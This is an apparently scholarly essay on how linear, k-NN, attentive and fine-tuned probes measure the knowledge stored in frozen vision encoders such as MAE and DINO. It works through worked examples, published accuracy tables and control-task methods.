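Xu and colleagues also argue that V-information is much easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. They prove that, for predictor families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labelled examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as relative to an observer and gives a version for single examples. This version is negative when the observer would have assigned the correct answer a higher probability without the input.

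V-information differs from probe accuracy in two ways. It is defined using the best rule in the family, whereas a probe's rule has to be learned from *n* labelled images. It also uses log loss, which depends on the probability the rule gives the correct category, while accuracy depends only on which category the rule ranks first.

k-NN fits the scheme less neatly. With unlimited labelled images and a *k* that grows slowly enough, a nearest-neighbour vote by cosine similarity gets as close as one likes to the best possible use of the features' directions. Its limits come from the finite number of stored images and from the way it measures similarity.

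### Untangling

The neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox had a similar idea earlier. In *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), they asked why recognising objects is hard for the brain when the eyes already take in all the information it needs. The retina sends each glimpse to the brain through about a million nerve cells, so one can picture the glimpse as a point in a million-dimensional space. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point travels over a curved surface, and another person's face traces a different surface. In the retina's space the two surfaces are tangled like crumpled sheets of paper. They don't cross, so the information that distinguishes the faces is there, but no flat boundary separates them.

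On this account, the visual system untangles the surfaces until a flat boundary can separate them. An object's identity is only implicit in the retina, and it becomes explicit in a later area once a linear rule can read it. DiCarlo and Cox cite recordings from about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Linear classifiers could tell an object's category from these neurons despite changes in its position and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated population, of the same size, of neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

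Experiments can measure the information in features separately from the information a probe can reach. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* treats the mutual information between a neuron's responses and an object's identity as an upper limit, and tests how much of it a linear decoder can extract across 23 views of each object. Linear separability increased from V1 to a later visual area.

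Separability can also be a matter of degree. *Two Speeds of Learning* measures it by critical dimension, the smallest number of random directions onto which the features can be projected with the classes still linearly separable at least half the time. Two encoders might both allow a perfect linear probe, but the one with the lower critical dimension separates the classes more robustly.

### Why a linear reader?

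DiCarlo and Cox give a biological reason for choosing linear rules. A single neuron can apply one by summing weighted inputs and firing if the total passes a threshold, so a linearly readable category is one step away from influencing the rest of the brain. They report that nonlinear classifiers did not do much better on the inferotemporal recordings. Similarly, most artificial networks that classify end in a linear layer. A linear rule is also too simple to do much of the computation itself.

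The objection is that the line between representing a category and deciding on it is a convention. One could describe recognition as a single complicated rule applied to the retina, or as a long series of transformations followed by a simple rule. DiCarlo and Cox concede that the difference is computationally "largely terminology", but they prefer the second description because it breaks the problem into parts that match the anatomy.

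Some neuroscientists would use a different standard. *Invariant visual object recognition*, a review of models of the visual system, requires single neurons to respond to an object regardless of its position or the viewing angle, and rejects models that rely on a powerful decoder to achieve this afterwards. DiCarlo and Cox reject that standard. In their simulations, a linear decoder could identify an object from a group of neurons that each tolerated only limited changes. The group also preserved information about the object's pose, which perfectly invariant neurons would have discarded.

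Linear readability may also be too generous a standard. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* reports recordings from human visual cortex using images designed to separate an object's shape from its category. Linear decoders reliably identified the category even in sets of recordings where the neurons responded only to shape.

The case for linear probes is therefore strongest when a linear model will use the features. An image search engine compares features by similarity, so k-NN comes closer to measuring the information it can use. A segmentation system may use each patch's features separately. No single family *V* is right for all these systems, and changing the family can reverse the ranking of two encoders. Three artificial examples show how. Each has two equally common classes, so guessing scores 50%.

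### Four clusters and a product

Suppose an encoder outputs two features, and its images form four tight clusters of equal size at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An image belongs to class A if the product of its features is positive and to class B if it is negative, so each class consists of two diagonally opposite clusters.

No linear rule can classify all four clusters correctly. Suppose one did, giving positive totals to class A and negative totals to class B. Adding its totals at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) cancels the weights and leaves twice the offset, which must be positive. Adding its totals at the other two corners also leaves twice the offset, which must now be negative, a contradiction. A linear rule can classify three clusters correctly. For example, the rule "A if the features add up to more than 1" fails only at (−1, −1). The best linear accuracy is therefore 75%.

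A softmax probe would not reliably reach even 75% accuracy, although a linear rule with that accuracy exists. By symmetry, the weights that minimise the probe's cross-entropy are all zero, so it gives every image a probability of one half, and the V-information for this probe is exactly zero. With a finite sample, the fitted weights depend on small imbalances in the sample. The probe correctly classifies the clusters that happen to be slightly overrepresented, so its accuracy on new images averages about 50%.

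A nearest-neighbour vote classifies almost every image correctly, because an image's nearest neighbours come from its own cluster. Adding the product of the two features as a third feature would raise the linear probe's accuracy to 100%. The product adds no information, since it can be computed from the other two features.

### One useful feature among a hundred noisy ones

Suppose an encoder outputs 101 features. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other hundred are pure noise with a standard deviation of 10.

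The best linear rule uses only the sign of the first feature. It fails only when noise pushes that feature across zero, which is two standard deviations away, so it scores 97.7%. A linear classifier has to learn this rule from data. By a standard approximation, one fitted by least squares to 200 labelled images would score about 90%, and one fitted to 10,000 would score within 0.1 percentage points of the best rule.

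k-NN has no way to ignore the noise. Each feature vector has a length of about 100, nearly all of it noise. Agreement on the useful feature therefore raises the cosine similarity of two images by about 1/(100 × 100), or 0.0001. Chance agreement among the noisy features makes the similarity vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1, a thousand times as much. With 10,000 stored images and *k* = 20, the vote would be right less than 51% of the time.

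Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the useful feature count as much as any other, and k-NN's accuracy rises to roughly 85%. The rescaling is invertible and linear, so it changes neither the mutual information nor the best linear rule.

A milder version of this problem occurs in real encoders. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) studied encoders trained by masking, such as MAE. Much of the variation in their patch tokens reflects where a patch lies rather than what it shows. The study found the feature directions responsible by comparing an encoder's responses to photographs and to synthetic noise images, since a direction that responds the same way to both can't depend on the content. Suppressing these directions raised the accuracy of a k-NN vote over MAE's patches from 59.3% to 60.6%. DINO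 had no directions above the study's threshold, and its accuracy stayed the same. The main tests didn't use trained readouts because those can learn to ignore the noise.

### A signal in one patch

In the last example, the class depends on something small that can appear anywhere, such as a lesion in a medical scan. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) analysed a model of this in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*. In their model, an image consists of *L* patch tokens of random noise with standard deviation 1 in every direction. In images of the positive class, one patch also contains a signal of strength θ in a fixed direction, and the position of that patch varies from image to image.

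Take 196 patches and θ = 6, which makes the signal stand out clearly within its own patch. Averaging the patches divides the signal by 196, to 0.031, but divides the noise only by the square root of 196, to 0.071. The averages of the two classes then differ by only 0.43 standard deviations. With equally common classes, the best linear rule puts its threshold halfway between them and has accuracy

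$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta}{2\sqrt{L}}\right) = \Phi(0.214) \approx 58.5\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 95%, the signal would need a strength of 46.

An attentive probe computes a weighted average instead. It learns a vector *q* and weights each patch token *x*<sub>j</sub> by how well it matches *q*:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\beta\, q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \exp(\beta\, q \cdot x_l)}, \qquad \text{output} = w \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_j x_j + b$$

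If *q* points in the direction of the signal and β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the best-matching patch. The strength of that match is nearly always between 2 and 4 in images without the signal, where all 196 patches are noise, and usually close to 6 in images with it. A threshold of 3.9 on that strength classifies about 98.6% of images correctly.

The gap widens as the number of patches grows. Barnfield and colleagues prove that for long sequences, averaging needs a signal proportional to √*L*, while attention needs only slightly more than √(2 ln *L*). For 196 patches these quantities are 14 and 3.2, and for 784 patches they are 28 and 3.7. These results assume the best possible settings for both methods. They also show that two steps of training can be enough to turn *q* towards the signal, although with badly chosen training settings it can point the opposite way.

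Similar results hold for predicting a number instead of a class. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) shows that on one such task, linear predictors do no better than a constant guess, while an attention-based reader approaches the best possible error. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax attention can reach the best possible error on this task, but a simplified linear version can't.

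Averaging the patch tokens destroys most of the information, so no classifier could do better than 58.5% on the averaged features. With the four clusters, the linear probe failed even though the information was still in the features, and a different classifier could recover it. Joining the 196 patch tokens end to end would keep all the information, but a linear probe still couldn't use it well, because its weight for each position is fixed while the position of the signal varies between images.

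An attentive probe that beats a linear probe on averaged features may do so because the averaging removed useful information. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) notes that average pooling amounts to attention with equal weights on all patches. With unlimited labelled images, an attentive probe on patch tokens should therefore do at least as well as a linear probe on their average. With few labels it could do worse, because it has to learn how to weight the patches as well as how to classify the result.

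## How linear, nearest-neighbour, attentive and fine-tuned scores disagree

Real encoders also score very differently depending on the evaluation method. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* compares encoders on ImageNet with a k-NN vote, a linear probe and an attentive probe, all of which leave the encoder frozen. It also lists accuracy after fine-tuning, which trains the encoder's own weights along with the classifier. The table shows a selection of these scores in percent, with a dash where the study has none.

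| Encoder | Training task | k-NN | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S | predict hidden pixels | 26.7 | 47.4 | 64.6 | 80.6 |
| MAE, ViT-B | predict hidden pixels | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| MAE, ViT-L | predict hidden pixels | 58.2 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | predict hidden pixels | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| CAPI, ViT-L | predict clusters of hidden patches | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | – |
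| BYOL, ResNet-50 | match views | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| DINO, ViT-B | match views | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | match views and predict hidden patches | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | match views and predict hidden patches | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 | – |
| DINOv3, ViT-L | match views and predict hidden patches | 85.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 | – |
| DiT-XL | generate images by removing noise | 8.3 | 32.7 | 57.0 | – |
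| CLIP, ViT-L | match images to captions | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | – |

DINO's three frozen scores lie within 1.7 points of each other, while SimMIM's span 50 points. Measured by k-NN accuracy, SimMIM stores about a fifth as much knowledge of ImageNet as DINO does, but after fine-tuning it scores a point higher than DINO.

That one-point lead means little, because the fine-tuned scores come from the encoders' original papers, which used different training recipes. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, list 83.6% for a fine-tuned DINO ViT-B, where the table has 82.8%. The study also counts BEiT v2 among the masked encoders. I leave it out of the table because, as

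Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022) note in *Stare at What You See* that the model's training targets come from CLIP, so the model didn't learn from images alone.

The measured ranking of some encoders changes with the scoring method. MAE's ViT-B trails BYOL by 18.7 points under k-NN and by 6.6 under a linear probe, but leads by 0.5 under an attentive probe. CAPI also trails CLIP under k-NN and a linear probe, but leads by 0.2 under an attentive probe. Each score comes from 50,000 test images and has a standard error of just under 0.2 points, so both leads are too small to show which encoder is better. The gap between MAE and BYOL shrinks from 18.7 points to almost nothing, which is stronger evidence that the probes measure different things.

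### Reversals among newer encoders

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports larger reversals. One involves I-JEPA, which learns to predict a teacher network's final-layer representations of hidden patches. With a ViT-S, I-JEPA beats MAE by 2.6 points under a linear probe but loses by 4.5 points under an attentive probe.

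CAPI's ViT-L trails Bootleg's by 1.5 points under a linear probe on ImageNet but leads by 2.6 under an attentive probe. On iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of plant and animal species, the same change of probe takes CAPI from 13.6 points behind to 3.6 ahead. CAPI trained for much longer and uses smaller patches, so these results are weak evidence about which training task is better. But they show that the choice of probe can determine which of two fixed encoders scores higher.

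A change in training can also raise one probe's score and lower another's. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, started with four-layer networks and deepened them during training by inserting copies of existing layers. In a large MAE encoder, ViT-H, copying layers from the middle of the network raised linear accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered k-NN accuracy by 2.0 points compared with ordinary training. Copying the last layers raised k-NN accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered linear accuracy by 0.2 points.

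The next table adds these encoders, all trained on ImageNet. Dai and colleagues' CODI changes DINOv2's training by mixing a little of the class token's target into the target for each hidden patch.

| Encoder | Source | k-NN | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, ViT-B | Dai and colleagues | 79.2 | 81.2 | – | 84.3 |
| CODI, ViT-L | Dai and colleagues | 81.2 | 82.6 | – | – |
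| Bootleg, ViT-B | Lowe and colleagues | – | 76.7 | 79.2 | – |
| Bootleg, ViT-L | Lowe and colleagues | – | 79.1 | 80.6 | – |
| DINOv3, ViT-L, grown from the middle | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | 82.2 | 83.7 | – | – |
| MAE, ViT-L, grown from the end | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | 33.9 | 63.6 | – | – |

### How an attentive probe works

The attentive probe in the one-patch example weighted the patches with a single learned vector. The version behind the attentive scores in *Attention, Please!* has 32 such vectors, called queries. On a ViT-B, which outputs 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, it works like this:

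1. The probe takes the dot product of every patch token with every query, which gives each query 196 matching scores.
2. A softmax turns each query's scores into 196 weights that add up to 1.
3. A learned 768-by-768 matrix, the value matrix, transforms every patch token. The probe splits the 768 resulting numbers into 32 groups of 24.
4. Each query uses its weights to average its own group of 24 numbers over all the patches.
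5. The probe joins the 32 averages into one list of 768 numbers and applies a linear classifier.

If the columns of *X* are the patch tokens, *q*<sub>m</sub> is the *m*-th query and *W*<sub>m</sub> is that query's share of the value matrix, then

$$\alpha_m = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top q_m), \qquad y_m = W_m X \alpha_m$$

Training on the labelled images fits the queries (24,576 parameters), the value matrix (589,824) and the classifier (769,000) together. That is about 1.38 million parameters, 1.8 times as many as a linear probe has.

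The extra parameters might seem to explain the higher scores, but several variants on the same frozen MAE ViT-B show otherwise.

| Readout | Fitted parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of patch tokens | 769,000 | 66.7 |
| Linear, class token | 769,000 | 67.7 |
| 48 queries, output cut to 96 numbers | about 208,000 | 70.3 |
| One query, no value matrix | 769,769 | 71.7 |
| 12 queries with value matrix | about 1.37 million | 75.1 |
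| 32 queries with value matrix | about 1.38 million | 75.6 |

Compared with average pooling, a single query adds 769 parameters and raises accuracy by five points. The probe with 48 queries and a shortened output has barely a quarter of the linear probe's parameters but is more accurate. The probe from the video model V-JEPA, which is essentially a full transformer block, reaches only 74.1%. The ability to weight patches unequally therefore matters more than the number of parameters.

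Adding a value matrix between average pooling and a linear classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%, even though it can't make any new rule available, because two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. A gap of about one percentage point between two readouts can therefore come entirely from how well each was trained.

An attentive probe on MAE can do well with few labels, even though it has more to learn from them than a linear probe does. With 5% of ImageNet's training images, or about 64,000, it scored 60.9% and closed 75% of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning, compared with 50% when all the labels were available.

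### Information spread over patches and layers

An attentive probe scores 7.9 points higher than a linear probe on MAE, but only 0.5 points higher on DINO. The training tasks may explain the difference. DINO's loss compares class tokens, so training gathers information about the whole image in the class token. MAE's loss depends only on the predicted pixels of hidden patches, so it doesn't require any single token to summarise the image.

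The study tested whether the probe's gains come from finding the object. The researchers replaced one query's weights at a time with equal weights and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell most for queries that had put most of their weight inside the object's bounding box. This is a correlation across queries, but it fits the explanation that averaging dilutes the object with background.

Running k-NN on the 768 numbers that the attentive probe passes to its classifier raised MAE's accuracy from 46.1% to 70.5%. The same probe, still fitted only to ImageNet, raised k-NN accuracy on a dataset of car models from 9.5% to 31.4%. The encoder hadn't changed, so its patch tokens must have held much more information than the original k-NN scores reflected. But the probe's patch weights and value matrix were both fitted using labels, so the higher scores lack k-NN's usual advantage of requiring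 no fitting.

The best layer also depends on the probe. On MAE's ViT-B, linear accuracy rises from 45.8% at the sixth layer to 64.5% at the ninth and 67.7% at the twelfth and last. Attentive accuracy is 69.6% at the sixth layer, 75.4% at the ninth, 75.9% at the tenth and 75.6% at the last. The attentive scores suggest that nearly all the information about ImageNet's categories is present by the ninth layer, and that the last three layers mostly make it easier for a linear probe to use. The linear scores alone would suggest that those layers are still adding such information.

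A score from the class token can also miss changes in the patch tokens, so whether an encoder seems to have gained knowledge can depend on which tokens are scored. Dai and colleagues trained a DINOv2 ViT-S on ImageNet and found that k-NN accuracy on the class token rose from 75.9% to 76.9% between 625,000 and 1 million training steps. Over the same steps, a linear readout that labels image regions from the patch tokens got worse, with its overlap with the correct regions falling from 69.4% to 68.3%.

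Pooling makes even k-NN scores hard to compare between papers. For a MAE ViT-B, Dai and colleagues report 18.4%, *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) reports 27.3%, and *Attention, Please!* reports 46.1%. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues got 59.3% by letting each patch vote separately and then combining the votes. The same method gave DINO 66.1%, ten points below its usual class-token score. The gap between DINO and MAE is 30 points in the first table and under 7 with patch votes.

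The encoders behind these figures may differ in training length, and MAE and DINO combined votes differently, but the choice of tokens probably accounts for much of the spread. Although k-NN has few settings, its scores can still be sensitive to them.

Linear and k-NN scores in the same table sometimes come from different features. For DINO's ViT-S, the linear probe uses class tokens from four layers, while k-NN uses only the last layer's. The extra layers account for 0.9 points of the linear probe's 2.5-point lead.

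### Unscaled features and the probe's training recipe

Linear probes have a different weakness because their training can fail to find a good linear rule. Lee and colleagues fitted linear probes to published encoders, using the recipes from the papers on DINO, MAE and the contrastive method MoCo v3 for each encoder. The recipes differ in batch size, learning rate and other settings, and only MAE's normalises the features. They then added normalisation to the other two. DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, serves as a reference.

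| Encoder | k-NN | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO recipe, normalised | MoCo v3 recipe, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ViT-S | 79.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| DINO, ViT-S | 74.4 | 76.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-S | 68.2 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 27.3 | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

DINO beats MoCo v3 by 29 points with DINO's recipe but loses by almost 3 with MoCo v3's. With normalisation, DINO wins by about 3 points under all three recipes.

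Probe scores vary between recipes because, in ordinary gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to the size of the feature it multiplies. A learning rate that suits one encoder can therefore be far too high or too low for another whose features are spread more widely. MAE's and MoCo v3's features have an unusually wide spread, and their scores varied most between recipes.

Normalising the features doesn't change what the best linear rule can achieve. MAE's rise from 32.3% to 67.4% under the DINO recipe therefore reflects a better fit to the same encoder. Poor fits may also explain two odd linear-probe scores in Dai and colleagues' comparison, 39.2% on MAE's ViT-B and 60.8% on MoCo v3's, which is below its k-NN score of 71.3%. A linear rule can do worse than k-NN, as the four clusters showed, but poor fits seem more likely here, even though the researchers tried a range of settings.

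Normalised linear scores for MAE agree well across papers. Its ViT-B scores 67.4% in Lee's study, 67.7% in *Attention, Please!* and 67.2% in Lowe and colleagues' paper. Scores for other encoders agree less well. CAPI's linear score, for example, is 81.5% in *Attention, Please!* and 77.6% in Lowe and colleagues' paper, though its attentive scores, 83.6% and 83.2%, are close.

Normalisation also made the linear ranking agree with the k-NN ranking. In Lee's experiment, k-NN and each normalised recipe ranked all seven encoders in the same order, and Marks and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 in their larger comparison. These results support using either score to rank encoders, but not to measure how much knowledge an encoder stores, because MAE's two scores still differ by 40 points.

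### How much does position explain?

The positional variation that Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found in the patch tokens could also lower MAE's k-NN score. They found it in every masked encoder they tested, mainly as directions that separate left from right and top from bottom. It probably arises because a network needs a hidden patch's position to fill the patch in.

Position probably explains little of the disagreement between image-level scores. Suppressing the position directions raised MAE's patch-vote accuracy by only 1.3 points and DINOv3's by 0.01. If position adds the same signal to the same grid of tokens in every photograph, averaging the tokens makes that signal the same constant for every image. DINOv3's patch tokens also encode position strongly, yet its k-NN score is within 1.3 points of its linear score.

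Much of MAE's gap must therefore have other causes. One plausible cause is that predicting pixels requires information about colour, lighting and texture, which can dominate the similarity between two images but does little to identify their category. The suppression experiment can't test this explanation because it removes only directions that respond the same way to photographs and noise.

### Do masked encoders have strong but nonlinear features?

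Kaiming He and colleagues argued instead that MAE's linear scores are low because its features, though strong, are nonlinear. MAE's high fine-tuned scores seem to support this. But fine-tuning changes the features, so a fair test has to keep the encoder frozen and change only the readout.

The attentive probe provides part of that test. It recovers 7.9 of the 15.9 points between MAE's linear and fine-tuned scores. Its only nonlinear step is the choice of patch weights, so the recovered points show that useful information is spread unevenly over the image, not that categories depend on complicated combinations of features within a patch, as in the four-cluster example. For this half of the gap, "strong but scattered" describes MAE better than "strong but nonlinear". The other half appears only after training changes the encoder, so it can't be credited to the frozen features.

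Marks and colleagues attribute most of the difference between masked and view-matching encoders to architecture instead. This is a sensible objection to comparisons like MAE with BYOL, which set a transformer against a ResNet. The first table allows a better comparison, between four ViT-B encoders trained on ImageNet:

| Encoder, all ViT-B | Linear | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 51.5 | 83.8 | 32.3 |
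| MAE | 67.7 | 83.6 | 15.9 |
| DINO | 77.3 | 82.8 | 5.5 |
| iBOT | 78.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 |

The gaps range from 5 to 32 points even though every row has the same architecture, so architecture can't explain them. It does seem to explain the fine-tuned scores, which are within 1.2 points of each other and well above the ResNet's 77.7%. Xue and colleagues list six masked ViT-B encoders whose targets don't come from CLIP, and the fine-tuned scores of these encoders are similarly close, from 83.2% to 84.2%. The gap also varies with model size, shrinking for MAE from 33.2 points with ViT-S to 9.9 with ViT-L.

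Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of frozen scores by training MAE and DINOv3 on ImageNet with the same ViT-L architecture. MAE scored 31.4% with k-NN and 60.3% with a linear probe, while DINOv3 scored 82.2% and 83.4%. MAE was trained for about 160 passes over the images, compared with 1,600 in its original recipe. But even the fully trained MAE ViT-L in the first table has an 18-point gap between k-NN and linear accuracy, compared with 1.2 points for this DINOv3. So even with the same architecture, the training task has a large effect on how easily a simple probe can read the categories.

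### Why fine-tuning scores a different network

Fine-tuning is the most accurate of the four methods and the least informative about the frozen encoder. It starts from the encoder's weights and changes them to fit the labels. For a ViT-B, it adjusts about 87 million parameters, compared with 769,000 for the linear probe. The definition of probe accuracy requires *f* to stay fixed while a classifier is fitted to the labels. Fine-tuning changes *f* as well, so its score measures the changed encoder. *Attention, Please!* describes fine-tuning as a test of pre-training's value as an initialisation.

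A vision encoder can reach much of its fine-tuned score without any pretext task. DeiT's ViT-S, trained only with labels, reaches 79.8% on ImageNet. Fine-tuned ViT-S encoders reach 80.6% with MAE, 82.0% with DINO and 82.7% with CODI. The recipes differ, but self-supervised training seems to add roughly one to three points. This gain is useful in engineering, but it is a poor measure of everything the encoder had learned before fine-tuning.

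Fine-tuned scores on other datasets depend even more on the recipe than linear scores do. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned DINO's ViT-S to recognise car models and got 92.2% with DINO's recipe but 11.0% with MoCo v3's. DeiT scored between 88% and 89% with both. Lee and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used during the original self-supervised training. Changing the weight decay had little effect on k-NN or linear scores, so two encoders can have similar scores on both probes but respond very differently to fine-tuning.

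Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one of the methods between probing and fine-tuning, adds small trainable corrections to the encoder's weight matrices. On MAE's ViT-B, the best LoRA version reached 76.7% with 1.95 million fitted parameters, slightly above the attentive probe's 75.6%. But a LoRA version fitted to car models lowered k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 46.1% to 45.8%, while an attentive probe fitted to the same cars raised it to 51.7%. Whether a method tests the encoder or changes it therefore depends on whether the encoder's weights stay fixed, not on how many parameters are fitted.

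### Which probe should define knowledge?

Defining an encoder's stored knowledge by probe accuracy requires a way to handle these disagreements. One option is to use the weakest probe, so that the classifier contributes as little as possible to the score. This would put SimMIM's knowledge of ImageNet at 15%. But a weak probe is very sensitive to the form of the features. Rescaling them or pooling them differently can change a k-NN score by tens of points, and it would be strange to say that dividing each feature by a constant had taught the encoder something. The weakest probe is a good choice for a system that compares images by similarity, but that doesn't make it a good measure of what the encoder has stored.

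The opposite option is to credit the encoder with whatever the strongest probe can extract. This avoids penalising MAE for scattering information over patches, but it also gives full credit to an encoder that just returns the image's pixels, because a deep enough readout could learn to classify them from scratch. Limiting the size of the readout would prevent this, but the definition doesn't supply a limit. Within one family of probes, accuracy on MAE levels off at about 75.5%, with no gain from 32 queries to 128, but a plateau for one probe design doesn't justify a general limit.

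The third option is to define knowledge relative to a probe, as the full definition already does through *F*. The knowledge of ImageNet's categories in MAE's ViT-B is then 67.7% relative to a linear probe on its class token and 75.6% relative to an attentive probe on its patches. Hempel's objection to multiplying concepts applies, but it is less serious because the probes are related. An attentive probe can reproduce average pooling by weighting all patches equally, so the two scores are points on one scale of increasingly flexible readouts. *Attention, Please!* shows that scale directly by plotting accuracy against the number of fitted parameters.

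This option is the most defensible of the three, but it leaves some questions about which encoder knows more without an answer. iBOT's ViT-B can be said to know more than MAE's because it scores higher with all three frozen probes, whereas the order of MAE and BYOL depends on the probe. Naming the family of probes isn't enough either, since MAE scored 32.3% and 67.4% with two linear probes that differed only in normalisation. A usable statement also has to include the tokens, the layer and the fitting procedure, along with some evidence that the fit came close to the best rule in the family.

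## Separating what the encoder learned from what the probe or a random network supplies

An encoder's training may not account for all of a probe's accuracy on its features. The probe may have learned much of the task from its labelled images, and a network with random weights may already turn pixels into features that a simple probe can use. Alain and Bengio's 1% accuracy on raw pixels shows that a linear probe can do little with photographs alone, but it measures neither contribution.

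### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the vectors that ELMo, a language model, produces for the words in a sentence. Their control task replaces the real labels with random ones. They drew one of 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word in both the training and test sentences, so "cat" might always be labeled an adverb.

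What ELMo learned about grammar doesn't help with the control labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy *selectivity*. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second has far more capacity to memorise words. Cutting its hidden units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by 0.1 points.

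Selectivity can also rank features differently than accuracy does. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe there relies on it more. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

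*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same tag. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table with a fixed guess for unknown words, so success on it may be a poor guide to how easily a probe could learn grammar.

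### Why the control doesn't carry over to photographs

Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur. A probe can learn the random tag for "cat" from the training sentences and apply it in the test sentences. Photographs normally don't recur, so no probe can learn the random label of a test photograph from the training set. If each ImageNet photograph gets its own random label, every probe scores about 0.1% on the test set. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control, is then just accuracy minus 0.1 points, and it ranks probes exactly as accuracy does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs and doesn't mention that the inputs need to recur.

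Training a probe on shuffled labels can show how much it memorises from its training images. A theorem by the information theorist Thomas Cover implies that a linear rule with 768 features and an offset can fit half of all possible two-way labellings of 1,538 images, provided their features have no special alignment. It can fit almost none of the labellings of a much larger set. ImageNet's training set is over 800 times larger than 1,538 images, so a linear probe has little capacity to memorise arbitrary labels for it. A nearest-neighbour vote with *k* = 1 memorises all of them, because each stored image is its own nearest neighbour, but with shuffled labels it still scores at chance on new photographs. Memorising therefore can't inflate accuracy on new images unless the test set contains near-copies of training images.

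With images, the greater danger is that the probe learns a real rule for computing the category from features that barely separate it. Shuffled labels can't detect this because shuffling destroys the pattern the probe would learn. A suitable control has to keep the real labels and remove the encoder's training, by running the same probe on raw pixels or an untrained network.

Some image collections do have recurring units, such as several scans of one patient. Giving each patient one random label across the training and test sets would come close to the original control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control on the internal states of language models. It gives all states from the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Separately, it shuffles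 the real labels among states at the same position to test whether a probe distinguishes anything beyond position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones.

### What untrained networks already expose

The random-initialisation baseline is the score the same probe reaches on the same architecture with untrained weights. It was high in some early ImageNet comparisons. In Wu and colleagues' 2018 comparison, a linear classifier on the best layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, reached 17.1% with random weights, against 32.6% for the network trained to predict colours. The untrained network therefore reached more than half of the colourisation network's score. Random convolutional layers compare neighbouring pixels and pool the results over small regions, which makes some patterns easier to read than they are in the pixels.

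Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured which properties can be decoded from untrained networks and how training changes this. They generated 100,000 images by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these properties, then fitted linear probes for all three. Each probe chose among seven classes, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. Before training, probes on both networks decoded colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. A second set of images showed large letters made of small ones. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with a chance accuracy of 4.3%.

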